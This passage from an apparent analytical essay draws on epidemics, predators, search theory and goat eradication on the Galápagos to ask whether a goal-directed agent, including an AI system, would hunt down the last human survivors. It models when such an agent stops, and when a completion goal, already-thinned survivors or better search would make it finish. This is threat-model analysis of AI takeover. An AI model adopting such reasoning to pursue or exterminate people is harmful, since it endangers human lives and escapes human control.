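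A pathogen that has become milder can become deadlier again when its hosts change, as some strains of myxoma virus did. Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues (2022), in *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia*, tested strains collected between 2012 and 2015. Of the first five, three killed every laboratory rabbit within 9 to 13 days, about as fast as the virus of 1950. Another was so mild that five of the six rabbits were still eating and drinking when the researchers ended the trial on day 19. The deadliest strains appear to suppress the immune system so thoroughly that bacteria overrun the rabbit's organs. The team interprets this as a by-product of the virus evolving to keep spreading as wild rabbits evolved resistance. They doubt that the new death rates are comparable with the old ones, because antibacterial drugs prolong survival in the new form of the disease but made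 no difference in the original. Wild rabbits with inherited resistance would probably fare better than the laboratory animals.

### Immunity and isolation in 1918

Immunity can act within a single epidemic, which attenuation and inherited resistance usually cannot. There is surprisingly little direct evidence of how well immunity worked in the 1918 influenza pandemic. In one of the better studies, Armstrong and Hopkins of the US Public Health Service recorded who fell ill among the 689 residents of an island in Lake Erie during an outbreak in 1920. Among residents who had escaped influenza in 1918, 77% fell ill, compared with 48% of those who had been ill in 1918. Earlier infection had cut the risk by a little over a third, which is useful but far from the complete immunity assumed in the basic epidemic model. Protection may have been stronger during the pandemic itself, since this outbreak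 came two years later.

The lack of immunity is easier to see with measles. When the disease first reached isolated Pacific islands in the nineteenth century, it killed up to a quarter of the population, including healthy young adults. *Rapid mortality transition of Pacific Islands in the 19th century* attributes part of the toll to so many adults being ill at once that few people were left to care for the sick. Later measles epidemics in Fiji killed a progressively smaller share of those infected.

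Many communities in 1918 had little immunity and survived by keeping the virus out. The two halves of Samoa give the clearest comparison. From November 1918, American Samoa quarantined arriving passengers and crew for five days. *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* (McLeod, Baker and colleagues, 2008) reports that influenza did not arrive there until 1920, when it caused no recorded deaths. Western Samoa, under a separate administration, lost about a fifth of its people.

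Several towns in Alaska put guards on the trails. *Role of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions during 1918–1920 Influenza Pandemic, Alaska, USA* (Khakurel, Sattenspiel and Mamelund, 2025) uses newspapers, government records and death certificates to reconstruct what each community did. Eight places that shut out or quarantined travellers had no recorded deaths from influenza or pneumonia in the first wave, although sled roads, trails and railways connected them to infected towns. Cape Nome quarantined the last steamship of the season for only three days because the health officer saw no symptoms among the passengers, and more than 300 people there later died.

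| Place | Population | Deaths | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Samoa | about 8,000 | none recorded | Quarantine kept influenza out until 1920 |
| Fairbanks, Alaska | 3,511 | none recorded in the first wave | Travel restrictions and quarantine for 80 days |
| Cape Nome, Alaska | 3,924 | 334 (8.5%) | Officials lifted the quarantine after three days |
| Western Samoa | not given | 19–22% | Influenza spread rapidly, with little medical help and food shortages |
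| Okak, Labrador | 263 | 204 (78%) | A ship arrived with at least one infected crew member |

The Alaskan populations in the table come from the 1910 census, so the percentage for Cape Nome is approximate. The count for Okak comes from Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Global Relations and the Spanish Influenza*, which adds that the survivors burned the buildings and abandoned the settlement. *Influenza-Associated Mortality during the 1918–1919 Influenza Pandemic in Alaska and Labrador* (2013) compares 97 communities in Alaska with 37 in Labrador. The share of people who died ranged from less than 1% to 38% across regions of Alaska and from 1% to 75% across regions of Labrador. It reached 90% in some communities in both places.

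Okak is evidence that the share of infected people who die depends on the state of the community as well as on the pathogen. If influenza killed all 204 people, at least 78% of the residents caught it, and it killed at least 78% of those who did. Elsewhere the same pandemic killed perhaps 2.5% of the people who fell ill. Some of the residents may have died of cold or hunger without catching influenza, but that would support the same conclusion. A very large epidemic can raise the death rate among the infected because, when nearly everyone is ill at once, nobody is left to fetch wood, cook or nurse, and people die who would otherwise have recovered.

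Death rates differed among remote places. Influenza reached Greenland in 1919 and killed about 5% of the population, a far smaller share than in the worst-hit parts of Labrador, according to *The 1919–21 influenza pandemic in Greenland* (Ingholt, Simonsen and colleagues, 2024). Nutrition, weather, access to health care and exposure to earlier outbreaks may all have contributed to the differences. Indigenous people suffered most. *Body Size and Risk of Death During the 1918 Influenza Pandemic* reports that Alaska Native people made up about half of the territory's population but 83% of its recorded deaths from 1918 to 1920.

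The evidence for quarantine is observational, and the places that delayed influenza may have differed in other ways. Australia kept it out until January 1919 and lost 0.24% of its people, while New Zealand, with no systematic border control, lost 0.74%. Tasmania kept it out until August 1919 and lost only 0.08%. Its chief health officer thought the disease had become milder by then. McLeod and colleagues say this is possible but lacks good supporting data, and they also mention existing immunity, poverty and crowding. But none of these factors is needed to explain why a town the virus never entered had no deaths.

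Isolation protected people because influenza could reach them only through an infected traveller. It also kept them susceptible, so a single lapse could be disastrous, as at Cape Nome. Guards on a trail would be much less useful against an agent that was deliberately pursuing people, because it could find out where Fairbanks was and take another route.

### When thinning out the hosts is not enough

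Several of the worst outbreaks took place in sparse populations, although a shortage of hosts should slow a disease that depends on close contact. Labrador was among the emptiest inhabited places on Earth, but its people lived close together in small settlements, where the virus spread easily once it arrived. *Lethal plague outbreaks in Lake Baikal hunter-gatherers 5,500 years ago*, a study of ancient plague DNA, describes a much older example. Early plague strains lacked the genetic changes needed for spread by fleas, so it is uncertain how they travelled. Myxoma virus kept circulating in Australia after rabbit numbers had fallen by more than 90%, presumably because mosquitoes could carry it between surviving groups.

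Tasmanian devils are a harder test because their disease has no known reservoir. Devil facial tumour disease, the contagious cancer mentioned earlier, is nearly always fatal, and because it spreads through mating bites, its transmission should be at least partly frequency-dependent. *Quantifying 25 years of disease-caused declines in Tasmanian devil populations* (Cunningham et al., 2021) estimates that the island's wild population fell by 68%, from about 53,000 in 1996, when the disease was discovered, to 16,900 in 2020, and that local densities fell by 82%. Density made some difference, since the disease advanced more slowly where devils were scarce.

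Early models suggested that the disease might wipe out the devils. It has not, and Cunningham and colleagues expected the decline to level off within a decade. Researchers dispute whether transmission has already slowed. Patton and colleagues (2020), in *A transmissible cancer shifts from emergence to endemism in Tasmanian devils*, used tumour genomes to estimate that each infected devil had come to infect only about one other, down from about 3.5 at the peak. Stammnitz, Gori and Murchison (2024) found errors in the mutations used for this estimate and concluded in *No evidence that a transmissible cancer has shifted from emergence to endemism in Tasmanian devils* that the data could not support it. The devils' survival is encouraging, but it does not show why they have survived or whether they will continue to.

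The chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, which grows in the skin of frogs and other amphibians and releases swimming spores into the water, has done worse. In *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity*, Scheele and colleagues (2019) estimated that it had contributed to the decline of at least 501 species, 90 of them presumed extinct. Lambert and colleagues (2020) replied that the count rested on deficient data and methods, and that the number of affected species remains unknown. The true number could be well below 501 and still include many extinctions.

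*Assessing host extinction risk following exposure to Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* (Louca, Lampo and Doebeli, 2014) uses a mathematical model to explore how the fungus could kill the last frogs in a population. The simulations covered adults and tadpoles in a single body of water, usually for ten years, and varied all 25 of the model's parameters. With no outside source of spores, the frogs died out in 21% to 25% of the simulations. Extinction became almost certain when a large enough reservoir kept supplying spores. Other animals could supply them, since researchers have reported the fungus on waterbirds and crayfish.

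Spores that survive for a long time in water or mud can have a similar effect without any other host, because the remaining frogs are exposed to spores shed when there were many more frogs. In some species, tadpoles can carry the fungus without falling ill. These tadpoles help the fungus persist, but they also grow up to replace the dead adults. In the simulations without an outside reservoir, extinction was slightly less common when tadpoles tolerated the infection.

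These results come from a model, and the percentages depend on the parameter ranges chosen. The simulated populations are also small, with at most about a thousand adults, and biologists disagree about how long the spores survive in nature.

Scheele and colleagues found signs of recovery in 12% of the amphibian species that had declined, while 39% were still declining. Voyles and colleagues investigated why several frog species in Panama had started to return although the fungus was still present. They found that fungus collected years after the original outbreak was just as dangerous as fungus collected during it, but the frogs' skin secretions had become better at inhibiting the fungus (*Shifts in disease dynamics in a tropical amphibian assemblage are not due to pathogen attenuation*, 2018). As with the rabbits, recovery depended on survivors with better defences, so species that had already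 disappeared could not benefit.

The fungus has probably wiped out whole species of frogs, though it has no goal and does not search for them. An epidemic can therefore kill every member of a species, but it needs particular circumstances, such as a reservoir, to keep the last survivors in danger. A goal-directed agent could keep them in danger by looking for them. People have usually been better placed than the frogs because most recover and some can stay out of reach until an epidemic has passed, but both advantages depend on the disease and the population.

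## When a searcher or harvester stops, in theory

The fewer targets there are, the longer it usually takes to find the next one. This can end a pursuit when finding another target takes more effort than removing it is worth to the agent, much as a shortage of hosts ends an epidemic. Economists use this rising effort to explain why hunters often give up on a species before it is gone. Whether it stops a particular agent depends on what the agent gives up to keep searching and what it gains by removing a target.

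### Predators

A predator needs food to keep searching. Suppose a rare prey species would grow by a fraction *r* each year without predators, and each predator kills a fraction *a* of it each year. With *P* predators, the species grows at rate *r* − *aP*, so it shrinks if there are more than *r*/*a* predators. If *r* is 20% and *a* is 1%, the species can withstand up to 20 predators.

A specialist predator, which eats only one species, starves as that species becomes scarce. The number of predators then drops below *r*/*a* and the prey can recover. A predator that also eats a common species doesn't die off when the rare one becomes scarce. If the common species feeds 30 predators, the rare species shrinks by 10% a year however few are left. Holt and Bonsall (2017), in *Apparent Competition*, trace this idea to the ecologist A. J. Lotka, who applied it to fishing in 1924. He wrote that a rare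 fish living alone would be "protected by its very scarcity", because fishing for it would not pay. But if common fish cover the cost of trawling, trawlers keep catching the rare fish too, until none are left.

Golden eagles on California's Channel Islands lived partly on feral pigs and other introduced animals. *Does the Order of Invasive Species Removal Matter?* reports that as few as seven eagles could have caused the native island fox population to collapse. It also warns that removing the pigs first might have driven the foxes extinct, because hungry eagles would have hunted them more.

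When a severe winter suddenly reduced the number of deer, cougars took a year to decline. In the meantime they killed more caribou, whose populations fell by 40%, according to Serrouya (2015). When wildlife managers reduced moose gradually, wolf numbers fell too, and the wolves did not switch to caribou.

An AI system that ran its own power stations and factories could keep operating without finding more targets, but it might have no reason to keep looking for them.

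### The cost of the next target

During the Second World War, B. O. Koopman and others worked out a theory of how long it takes to find things. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) explains its simplest case, random search. A searcher travels a distance *L* through an area *A* and detects everything within a strip of width *W* along the way. Targets are equally likely to be anywhere, and the path crosses the area at random, so the searcher sometimes covers the same ground twice. Each short stretch of the path has a small, independent chance of passing a given target. Multiplying together the chances of missing it on every stretch gives

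chance of finding the target = 1 − exp(−*WL*/*A*)

If the searcher covers the same distance every day, *WL*/*A* grows steadily with time, and we can write it as *kt*, where *t* is the number of days and *k* is the share of the area that a day's search could cover without overlap. A searcher who removes every target it finds, starting from *N* targets, leaves on average

*n* = *N* exp(−*kt*)

With *n* targets left, the searcher finds about *kn* a day. If searching costs *c* a day, each removal costs *c*/(*kn*).

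For example, suppose an aircraft searches a region of 200,000 square kilometres, slightly smaller than Great Britain, for 10,000 targets. It flies 1,000 kilometres a day and detects everything in a strip two kilometres wide, so *k* is 1% a day. Each day costs $10,000, and removing a target once it is found costs nothing.

| Targets left | Average days to get there | Cost of the next removal |
|---|---|---|
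| 10,000 | 0 | $100 |
| 1,000 | 230 | $1,000 |
| 100 | 460 | $10,000 |
| 10 | 686 | $100,000 |
| 1 | 879 | $1,000,000 |

The first 9,900 removals cost $4.6 million in total, and the last 100 cost $5.2 million. The last removal costs $1 million on average, as much as the first 6,300 combined.

The risk to each remaining target is still 1% a day at the end, unlike in the density-dependent epidemic model. It falls only if the agent searches less, so the remaining targets stay at risk until the agent decides that more searching isn't worth the money.

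The total cost rises very slowly with the number of targets. Removing ten million targets from the same region would cost about $16.7 million, only 1.7 times as much as removing 10,000, because the aircraft would find the extra ones quickly. The model leaves out the cost of each removal itself, which would make large numbers more expensive but wouldn't make the last target harder to find.

Random search is also the least efficient kind that the U.S. Coast Guard expects of an organised effort. With enough flying to cover the area once, a random searcher finds 63% of the targets. An aircraft that flies evenly spaced parallel tracks finds 79% under the standard assumptions about human eyesight, and all of them with a perfect sensor. In the example, an aircraft with a perfect sensor would finish in 100 days for $1 million. The cost per removal would never rise, because each new strip would contain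 as many targets as the one before. Real searches fall between random and perfect, partly because targets move, perhaps onto ground already searched. Imperfect searching therefore causes part of the rise in cost, and an agent with better sensors and planning would face a smaller rise.

### A value for each removal

Suppose the agent gains a fixed amount *v* from each removal, as a hunter does who sells every animal at the same price. The next removal is worth its cost only while *v* is greater than *c*/(*kn*), so the agent stops when the number of targets has fallen to about

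*n* = *c*/(*kv*)

The agent in the example stops with about 100 targets left if each removal is worth $10,000, and with about 1,000 left if each is worth $1,000.

Fisheries economists use much the same rule. *Rarity Value and Species Extinction* (Courchamp, Angulo and colleagues, 2006) describes the standard model, in which hunters increase their effort while hunting is profitable and reduce it when it isn't. At a fixed price, the population never dies out, because the cost of catching each animal grows without limit as the population approaches zero. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction. Comment on Smith*, similarly concludes that when search costs rise in this way, hunting even a very slow-breeding species to extinction isn't best for society.

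"Never" is true only because this model, like the deterministic epidemic models, allows fractions of an individual. In the example, the most expensive removal costs $1 million, so an agent that values each removal at more than that will remove every target, even if it gains nothing extra by finishing.

The assumed costs matter a great deal in models of disease control too. *Optimal control prevents itself from eradicating stochastic disease epidemics* uses a flat cost for each control action, and notes that a cost that depended on the proportion of infected hosts removed would effectively rule out eradication.

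### A value for finishing

For some goals, an agent gains something only if no target is left. This gain is called the completion value. Suppose that in the example the completion value is $12 million and individual removals are worth nothing. The whole search costs about $9.8 million on average, so the agent should start. Finishing costs another $5.2 million when 100 targets are left and only $1 million when one is left, and it still brings in $12 million.

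The money already spent is gone either way, so it shouldn't affect the decision. The remaining cost keeps shrinking while the reward stays the same, so an agent that was right to start has no reason to stop unless its estimates change. Scarce targets discourage an agent that values each removal separately, but for this agent they mean that the reward is closer.

With a smaller completion value, survivors of a catastrophe could become worth pursuing because so few were left. An agent that would gain $6 million by finishing should not start on 10,000 targets, because the expected cost is too high. But if a plague or a war had already reduced them to fewer than about 225, the remaining cost would be below $6 million and the agent should finish them off.

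Finishing the eradication of a disease has a value of its own, because countries can relax their precautions once the disease no longer exists anywhere. *The economics of malaria control and elimination* gives the example of polio, where finishing eradication would have cost about $0.5 billion a year in a year with 27 wild cases, or $18 million for each case averted. Few health programmes would spend that much to prevent one case of any disease. But the review estimates that eradication will have saved at least $40–50 billion between 1988 and 2035. That figure overstates the reward for finishing because it includes savings already made, but it explains why the campaign continued. An unfinished campaign can waste much of the effort, which is why *Modelling the health impact and cost-effectiveness of lymphatic filariasis eradication* calls eradication "an all-or-nothing achievement".

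*Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck, 1992) studies when a firm should abandon a project that pays only on completion, such as a nuclear power plant or a new drug. It finds that the firm should continue as long as the expected cost of completion is below a critical value. One of its examples shows that an agent can be right to start a project and later right to abandon it. In the example, a finished project is worth $2.80. The first phase costs $1, and there is an even chance that the project will then need a second phase costing $4. The expected total cost is $3, more than the project is worth. The firm should start anyway, because it can quit if the second phase is needed, which gives it an average profit of −$1 + 0.5 × $2.80 = $0.40.

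Uncertainty about prices can justify a pause. Pindyck also considers a project that pays $3.20 and costs $3 now, but will cost $2 or $4 next period with equal probability. Starting now gains $0.20, while waiting and investing only if the cost falls gains $0.60 on average.

A long, fruitless search is the most likely reason for an agent's estimates to change. If the agent knows one target is left and that *k* is 1% a day, a year without success doesn't change the expected remaining cost of $1 million, just as a run of tails doesn't make heads more likely. But an agent that is unsure of *k* should suspect that this target is unusually well hidden, and its estimate of the remaining cost will rise.

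The agent may also not know whether anyone is left. Suppose it thinks one target remains with probability *p*, and none otherwise. Another day of searching costs *c* and has a chance *pk* of finding that target, so it is worthwhile only while *p* is greater than *c*/(*kB*), where *B* is the completion value. If *B* is $12 million, even an agent that wants everyone gone should stop once *p* falls below one in twelve, though someone may still be alive.

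### Targets that hide, gather or recover

In the basic model, all targets are equally easy to find. Suppose instead that 1,000 of the 10,000 are ten times as hard to find, so the aircraft has a 0.1% chance of finding each of these on a given day. After 460 days, about 720 targets are left instead of 100, and nearly nine in ten of them are the hard ones. An agent that gains $10,000 from each removal now stops with about 625 left. Removing everyone costs about $75 million instead of $9.8 million, so an agent that knew this in advance would no longer make the attempt for a completion value of $12 million. An agent that didn't know might start and then give up.

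If some targets are impossible to find, an agent cannot reach them all, however much it spends. Hiding therefore works against both kinds of agent, but it protects only the targets that hide well.

Gathering has the opposite effect. Sinn suggests that the catch per worker of Peruvian anchovy, which swim in schools, may stay high down to the last catch. Burgess, Costello and colleagues (2017), in *Range contraction enables harvesting to extinction*, looked for this effect in published data. They define catch flexibility, β, as the percentage by which the catch for a given effort drops when the population falls by 1%. In the random-search model, β is 1. It is lower if animals crowd into a smaller area as they decline, or if hunters compensate with skill and technology.

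The median β across 39 populations of aquatic animals was 0.56. At that value, a 99% decline makes each animal about 13 times as expensive to catch, instead of 100 times. In the aircraft example, the last 100 targets would account for about 12% of the total cost instead of 53%. The ranges of Atlantic and Pacific bluefin tuna, Bengal tigers and Asian elephants shrank proportionally faster than their numbers, so the cost of catching each animal might not rise. Burgess and colleagues note the irony that herding and schooling, which make animals easier for people to catch, evolved as defences against predators. Human survivors who gathered to help one another would also be easier to find.

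Targets may also breed, and if they multiply faster than the agent removes them, it can never finish. *Applying search theory to determine the feasibility of eradicating an invasive population* (Cacho, Hester and Spring, 2007) combines search theory with a population model to estimate how long eradicating weeds would take and how much it would cost. The estimates depend on how long the plants and seeds survive, how many seeds the plants produce and how easily searchers can detect them.

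Regrowth can also be a reason to finish. If the population grows at a rate *g*, holding it at *n* requires *gn* removals a year at a cost of *c*/(*kn*) each, so the yearly cost is *cg*/*k* whatever the number of targets. In the aircraft example, a population that doubled every year would cost about $700,000 a year to hold at 100, and finishing would pay for itself within ten years. A population that grew by 2% a year, which is fast for humans, would cost only $20,000 a year to hold, and finishing would cost as much as 260 years of control. An agent that only wants to keep human numbers down would save little by hunting the last survivors.

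A very small population may die out without further effort. In *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, Cropper considers a single owner who harvests a species that cannot recover below some minimum number. If the stock starts small enough, harvesting it to extinction is the most profitable choice, however patient the owner is. By the same logic, an agent with a completion value could stop early if the remaining people were too few or too scattered to have children. It would get its reward when the last of them died, which might take decades.

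### Searchers that improve

An agent that learns can raise *k* as *n* falls. For each removal to take the same effort while the population falls by 99%, *k* must rise a hundredfold. Learning where to look can provide much of that increase. If the agent works out that all remaining targets are in a tenth of the region, *k* rises tenfold with the same aircraft. The U.S. Coast Guard advises rescue coordinators to investigate vigorously because any clue to where survivors are reduces the area to search.

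Taylor and Weder (2023) write that improvements in harvesting technology alone have caused some of the best-known extinctions and near-extinctions. A pathogen can become better at infecting scarce hosts only if a suitable mutation arises and spreads, whereas an agent can change its method deliberately. But the people it pursues can learn too, so *k* won't necessarily rise.

Sometimes the agent doesn't need to search. Ecologists call it incidental predation when a predator kills a species that doesn't affect the predator's numbers. Holt and Bonsall give the unwanted catch of fishing nets as a human example and draw a comparison with pesticides that kill harmless species along with pests. If an agent's other activities made a region uninhabitable, the people there would die even if the agent gained nothing from their deaths, and being hard to find wouldn't protect them.

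### Value that rises with rarity

The fixed price in the harvesting model is often unrealistic. Courchamp and colleagues argue that people will pay more for a species because it is rare. If the price rises faster than the cost of finding the next animal, hunting stays profitable and continues, which makes the species rarer and raises the price further. They call this the anthropogenic Allee effect. A possible example is the great auk, a flightless seabird that people first killed for food and feathers. Once it was rare, collectors and museums competed for the last skins and eggs.

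In an earlier model of hunting, a population above a certain threshold survives and one below it dies out. In *High prices for rare species can drive large populations extinct*, Holden and McDonald-Madden (2017) tracked hunting effort as well as animal numbers and found no fixed threshold. A small population can survive if few hunters are active at the start, and a large one can die out if many are, because hunters take time to leave after hunting becomes unprofitable. If hunters can also count on a minimum price however common the species is, a population can start far above the old threshold and still go extinct.

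They illustrate this with African elephants. Both scenarios start with 300,000 elephants, and poachers initially receive $3,000 for each one. If the price doubles each time the population falls to a quarter of its size, the population eventually settles at about 10,300. If the price rises eightfold for the same decline, the elephants quickly go extinct.

Actual prices seldom rise that steeply. In 96 published estimates for fish and other aquatic products, Burgess and colleagues found that a 1% drop in supply typically raised the price by 0.22%. In their model, extinction generally requires this percentage to exceed β, which is typically much higher, at 0.56. Prices tend to be stable because buyers can switch to something else, and a perfect substitute would tend to prevent harvesting for profit from causing extinction. Burgess and colleagues also found no sign that rarity by itself raised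 the prices of several high-value species, after accounting for the size of the catch. But most of these data come from legal markets, and illegal ones may behave differently.

Rarity value can also combine with income from other species. Almeida, Bonachela and Lockwood (2023), in *Multiple co-occurring bioeconomic drivers of overexploitation can accelerate rare species extinction risk*, modelled the hunting of the ground pangolin, a scaly anteater. The short-term risk of extinction was greatest when hunters both sought out pangolins and took any they came across while hunting a common species.

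### Wanting as much as possible, or only enough

People sometimes assume that a maximiser, an agent that always tries to get as much of what it values as it can, would pursue every last target. This doesn't follow. A maximiser that gains $10,000 from each removal stops with 100 targets left because the next removal would leave it worse off. The following cases use the original aircraft example, with all targets equally easy to find:

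| What the maximiser gains | What it does |
|---|---|
| $10,000 for each removal | Stops with about 100 left |
| $10,000 for the first removal, then less in proportion to the number left | Stops with about 1,000 left |
| $10,000 for the first removal, then more in inverse proportion to the number left | Continues to the last |
| $12 million if none is left | Continues to the last, unless its estimates change |
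| $6 million if none is left | Does not start with 10,000, but would finish off 200 |

The falling value would apply to an agent that pursues people only because they might interfere with its plans. A few scattered survivors can interfere less than an organised society, so each removal benefits the agent less as the numbers fall. Such an agent would stop earlier than one with a fixed value per removal, unless it thought that even a single survivor could ruin its plans, which would amount to a completion value.

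*c* also depends on the agent's situation, because it represents whatever the agent gives up by searching. If the aircraft would otherwise sit idle, *c* is close to zero, and so is the stopping point *c*/(*kv*). A maximiser with idle resources and any preference for fewer survivors, however slight, would then search until none were left, while one that always had another good use for its resources would stop sooner, no matter how many resources it had.

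A satisficer is an agent that aims only for a result that is good enough. If removing 99% of the targets is enough, it has no reason to remove the last 1%, even if doing so would take no effort. It might still continue if it were indifferent between stopping and continuing and had nothing else to do.

A satisficer can be more dangerous than a maximiser if its standard of "enough" is strict. Suppose a satisficer stops only when it is 99.9% sure that nobody is left. The maximiser with a completion value of $12 million stops when the chance of a remaining survivor falls to about 8%. The satisficer searches for another 450 days and spends another $4.5 million to bring that chance down to 0.1%.

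A goal-directed agent may therefore continue past the point where an epidemic would stop, because some goals make even the last target worth the effort. Whether it does depends partly on what its goal rewards. An agent that wants territory, or safety from organised resistance, can get it while thousands of people are still alive, whereas one that gains only when nobody is left has more reason to continue after each death.

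## Eradication campaigns and hunting to extinction

Conservationists have removed goats, rats, cats and pigs from hundreds of islands, usually to save native species, and some recorded how much it cost to remove the last few animals. Outside human conflict, these campaigns are the closest anyone has come to directed pursuit, because the hunters wanted every animal gone and changed their methods as the animals became scarce.

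### The goats of Santiago

Sailors had introduced goats to Santiago, an uninhabited island of 585 square kilometres in the Galápagos, and the goats were destroying the plants that giant tortoises and other native animals depended on. Between 2001 and 2005 the Galápagos National Park and the Charles Darwin Foundation killed all the goats. *Archipelago-Wide Island Restoration in the Galápagos Islands* (Carrion, Donlan and colleagues, 2011) reports that the campaign removed 79,579 goats in 4.5 years for US$6.1 million. Most goats cost between $10 and $100 each to remove. The last 1,000 took a year and a half and cost $2 million, and the final few cost more than $10,000 each.

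The hunt began on the ground. *Galápagos Monday* (Hughes, 2012) describes how the organisers recruited local people, many of whom had never hunted, and taught them to use rifles, dogs, radios and satellite navigation. In the dry months, when the goats gathered in the highlands, hunters used air horns and gunfire to drive them between lines of netting up to 6.5 kilometres long and into corrals. Ground hunting killed 53,782 goats in about two years. In 2004 specialist hunters from New Zealand spent three months shooting goats from helicopters. Ground and aerial hunting together killed 98.5% of the goats.

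That left about 1,200, which were much harder to find. A member of the team that hunted goats on the neighbouring island of Isabela, quoted by National Geographic, said that removing 90% of an island's goats is relatively easy, but the survivors learn to hide and an expensive helicopter finds nothing. Carrion and colleagues mention goats hiding in bushes, caves and lava tunnels.

The hunters then used goats to find the remaining goats. They caught some, sterilised them, fitted them with radio collars and released them. Goats are sociable, so these "Judas goats" sought out the survivors. Hunters followed the radio signal, shot the other goats and spared the Judas goat so that it would find more. They used 213 Judas goats on Santiago. Some of the females also received hormones that kept them in heat for long periods, which drew males out of hiding. According to *Bio-Economics of Large-Scale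 Eradication of Feral Goats From Santiago Island, Galápagos* (Cruz, Carrion and colleagues, 2009), these females probably made the campaign shorter and cheaper.

The team then used what it had learned on Isabela, which is nearly eight times as large. Helicopter crews hunted each block of land until they were killing fewer than five goats an hour, then switched to Judas goats once goats were scarce everywhere.

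| | Santiago | Isabela |
|---|---|---|
| Killed by ground hunters | 66,213 (83%) | 2,637 (4%) |
| Killed from helicopters | 12,192 (15%) | 55,657 (89%) |
| Killed in Judas goat operations | 1,174 (1%) | 4,524 (7%) |
| Average cost per goat | $81 | $65 |
| Average cost per hectare | $110 | $9 |

When hunters killed the last goat on Santiago, nobody knew it was the last, so about a year later hunters with dogs covered the whole island again. They found only Judas goats. Confirming the result cost another $467,064, according to Cruz and colleagues. The park declared the island free of goats in 2006 and left about 20 Judas goats there as a permanent way to detect any other goats, according to Galápagos Conservancy's *Project Isabela*.

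Spending $10,000 on one goat made sense because goats breed so fast. They first reached Pinta, another island in the Galápagos, in the late 1950s, and by 1971 there were at least 20,000 there. A few survivors on Santiago could have undone the whole campaign, so killing each of the last goats was worth far more than preventing the harm that goat could do by itself. This reason to finish would be much weaker in a campaign against people, who reproduce far more slowly.

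### How much the change of methods explains

If each goat costs nothing to kill once found, the random-search model, in which the searcher never improves, predicts a much steeper rise in cost than the hunters recorded:

| | Random search | Santiago |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the total spent on the last 1,000 goats | 63% | 33% |
| Share of the total spent on the last 5% of goats | 75% | about 50% |
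| Average cost of the last 1,000, compared with the earlier ones | 134 times | 38 times |

The 50% figure is rough. Island Conservation's *Conservation Victories in Galápagos National Park* says the last 5% of Santiago's goats were as hard to remove as the first 95%, and Linda Cayot, who worked on the project, makes much the same point in Modern Farmer's *Exterminating the Goats of Galapagos* (2013).

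The hunters' ingenuity need not explain the whole difference. Once they found a goat, they still had to chase, corral and shoot it, and this cost mattered most at the start, when goats were easy to find. Suppose each goat cost $38 to kill once found, and the hunters never got better at finding them. Killing would then have cost about $3 million in total and searching about $3.1 million, and the last 1,000 goats would have accounted for $2 million, as they actually did. The $38 is a fitted figure, not one from the accounts, but it is well within the $10 to $100 that most goats cost.

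So the accounts alone cannot show that the hunters' adaptation made the last goats cheaper to kill. Herding may also have lowered the cost, since a hunter who finds one goat often finds several. But the surviving goats had become wary, which should have raised the cost above what would be expected from random search. It didn't, most likely because the hunters improved about as fast as the goats did. The hunters may well have needed to adapt to kill the last goats, even if adapting didn't make those goats cheap to kill.

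The lower costs on Isabela are also weaker evidence than they seem. The cost per hectare fell from $110 to $9 mostly because the goats were spread thinly over a much larger island. The cost per goat fell only from $81 to $65. That average also leaves out some of the goats that were most expensive to remove, because the Isabela campaign left a few alive in the south, near a small town. Removing another 50 goats there, along with 125 donkeys, later cost $318,000.

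### Stopping too early on Pinta

Pinta has a tenth of Santiago's area, but clearing it took three decades. Campbell, Donlan and colleagues (2004), in *Eradication of feral goats Capra hircus from Pinta Island, Galápagos, Ecuador*, report that hunters killed about 41,000 goats there between 1971 and 1979, more than half of them in 1972. These numbers may be too high because nobody checked the hunters' counts. Hunting effort peaked in 1977 and then declined, and after 1982 hunters visited only irregularly.

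Officials wrongly declared Pinta free of goats twice, in 1985 and 1990. Hunters killed 17 more goats between 1988 and 1990. An attempt to use a single Judas goat failed because of faulty equipment, poor training or both. Before each declaration, hunters had shot goats on their last trip, which should have suggested that more were left. Managers had relied on the hunters' word that none remained.

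The managers badly underestimated the chance that goats were left, so they stopped when finishing was still worth the effort. Campbell and colleagues say the problem was a lack of monitoring, not of money. Hunting effort fell as the goats became rare, when it should have risen.

A new campaign began in 1999 with better-trained hunters and 28 Judas goats, brought from other islands so that catching them would not frighten the goats on Pinta. Hunters killed 65 goats in two trips, and none of the goats they targeted escaped. In 1995, 250 days of work, including cutting trails and running boats, had yielded 23 goats. The 1999 eradication phase took about 255 days, counted the same way, and yielded nearly three times as many. This is some evidence that the new methods worked better, although there may have been more goats to find. The whole campaign from 1999 to 2003, including monitoring, cost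 only $72,000.

Between August 1999 and June 2003, hunters searched for 1,470 hours and found no goats. In October 2003, a team looking for the island's last tortoises found a male goat. It was almost certainly a new arrival, because its brown markings differed from those of the original black goats and fishermen had reportedly released goats on the island. Without the markings, nobody could have told whether it was a survivor, which would have meant the eradication had failed for a third time.

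### Smallpox and polio

Eradicating a disease means breaking every chain of infection, so a campaign targets infections rather than individual people or animals. Like goats being hunted, infections multiply, and missing even one can restart the problem.

Smallpox was well suited to eradication. Almost everyone who caught it developed a distinctive rash, survivors did not go on carrying the virus, and no animal harboured it. One dose of vaccine gave good protection. The World Health Organization began an intensified campaign in 1967, which relied heavily on mass vaccination at first and then increasingly on finding each case, isolating the patient and vaccinating the people nearby. Searchers went from house to house with photographs of the rash and offered rewards for reports. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. Officials kept searching for two years before certifying the result,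 and the organisation declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. The campaign aimed to end the disease rather than destroy every virus particle, so laboratories in the United States and Russia still hold the virus.

Polio is harder to find. Only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, so a single paralysed child may be the first sign of an outbreak that has already spread widely. Vaccination takes several doses, and the weakened virus in the oral vaccine can occasionally regain its ability to cause paralysis and spread among people who are not immune. Some parents refuse the vaccine, and militants in Pakistan and Afghanistan have killed vaccinators. Even so, the campaign that began in 1988 has eradicated two of the three types of wild poliovirus.

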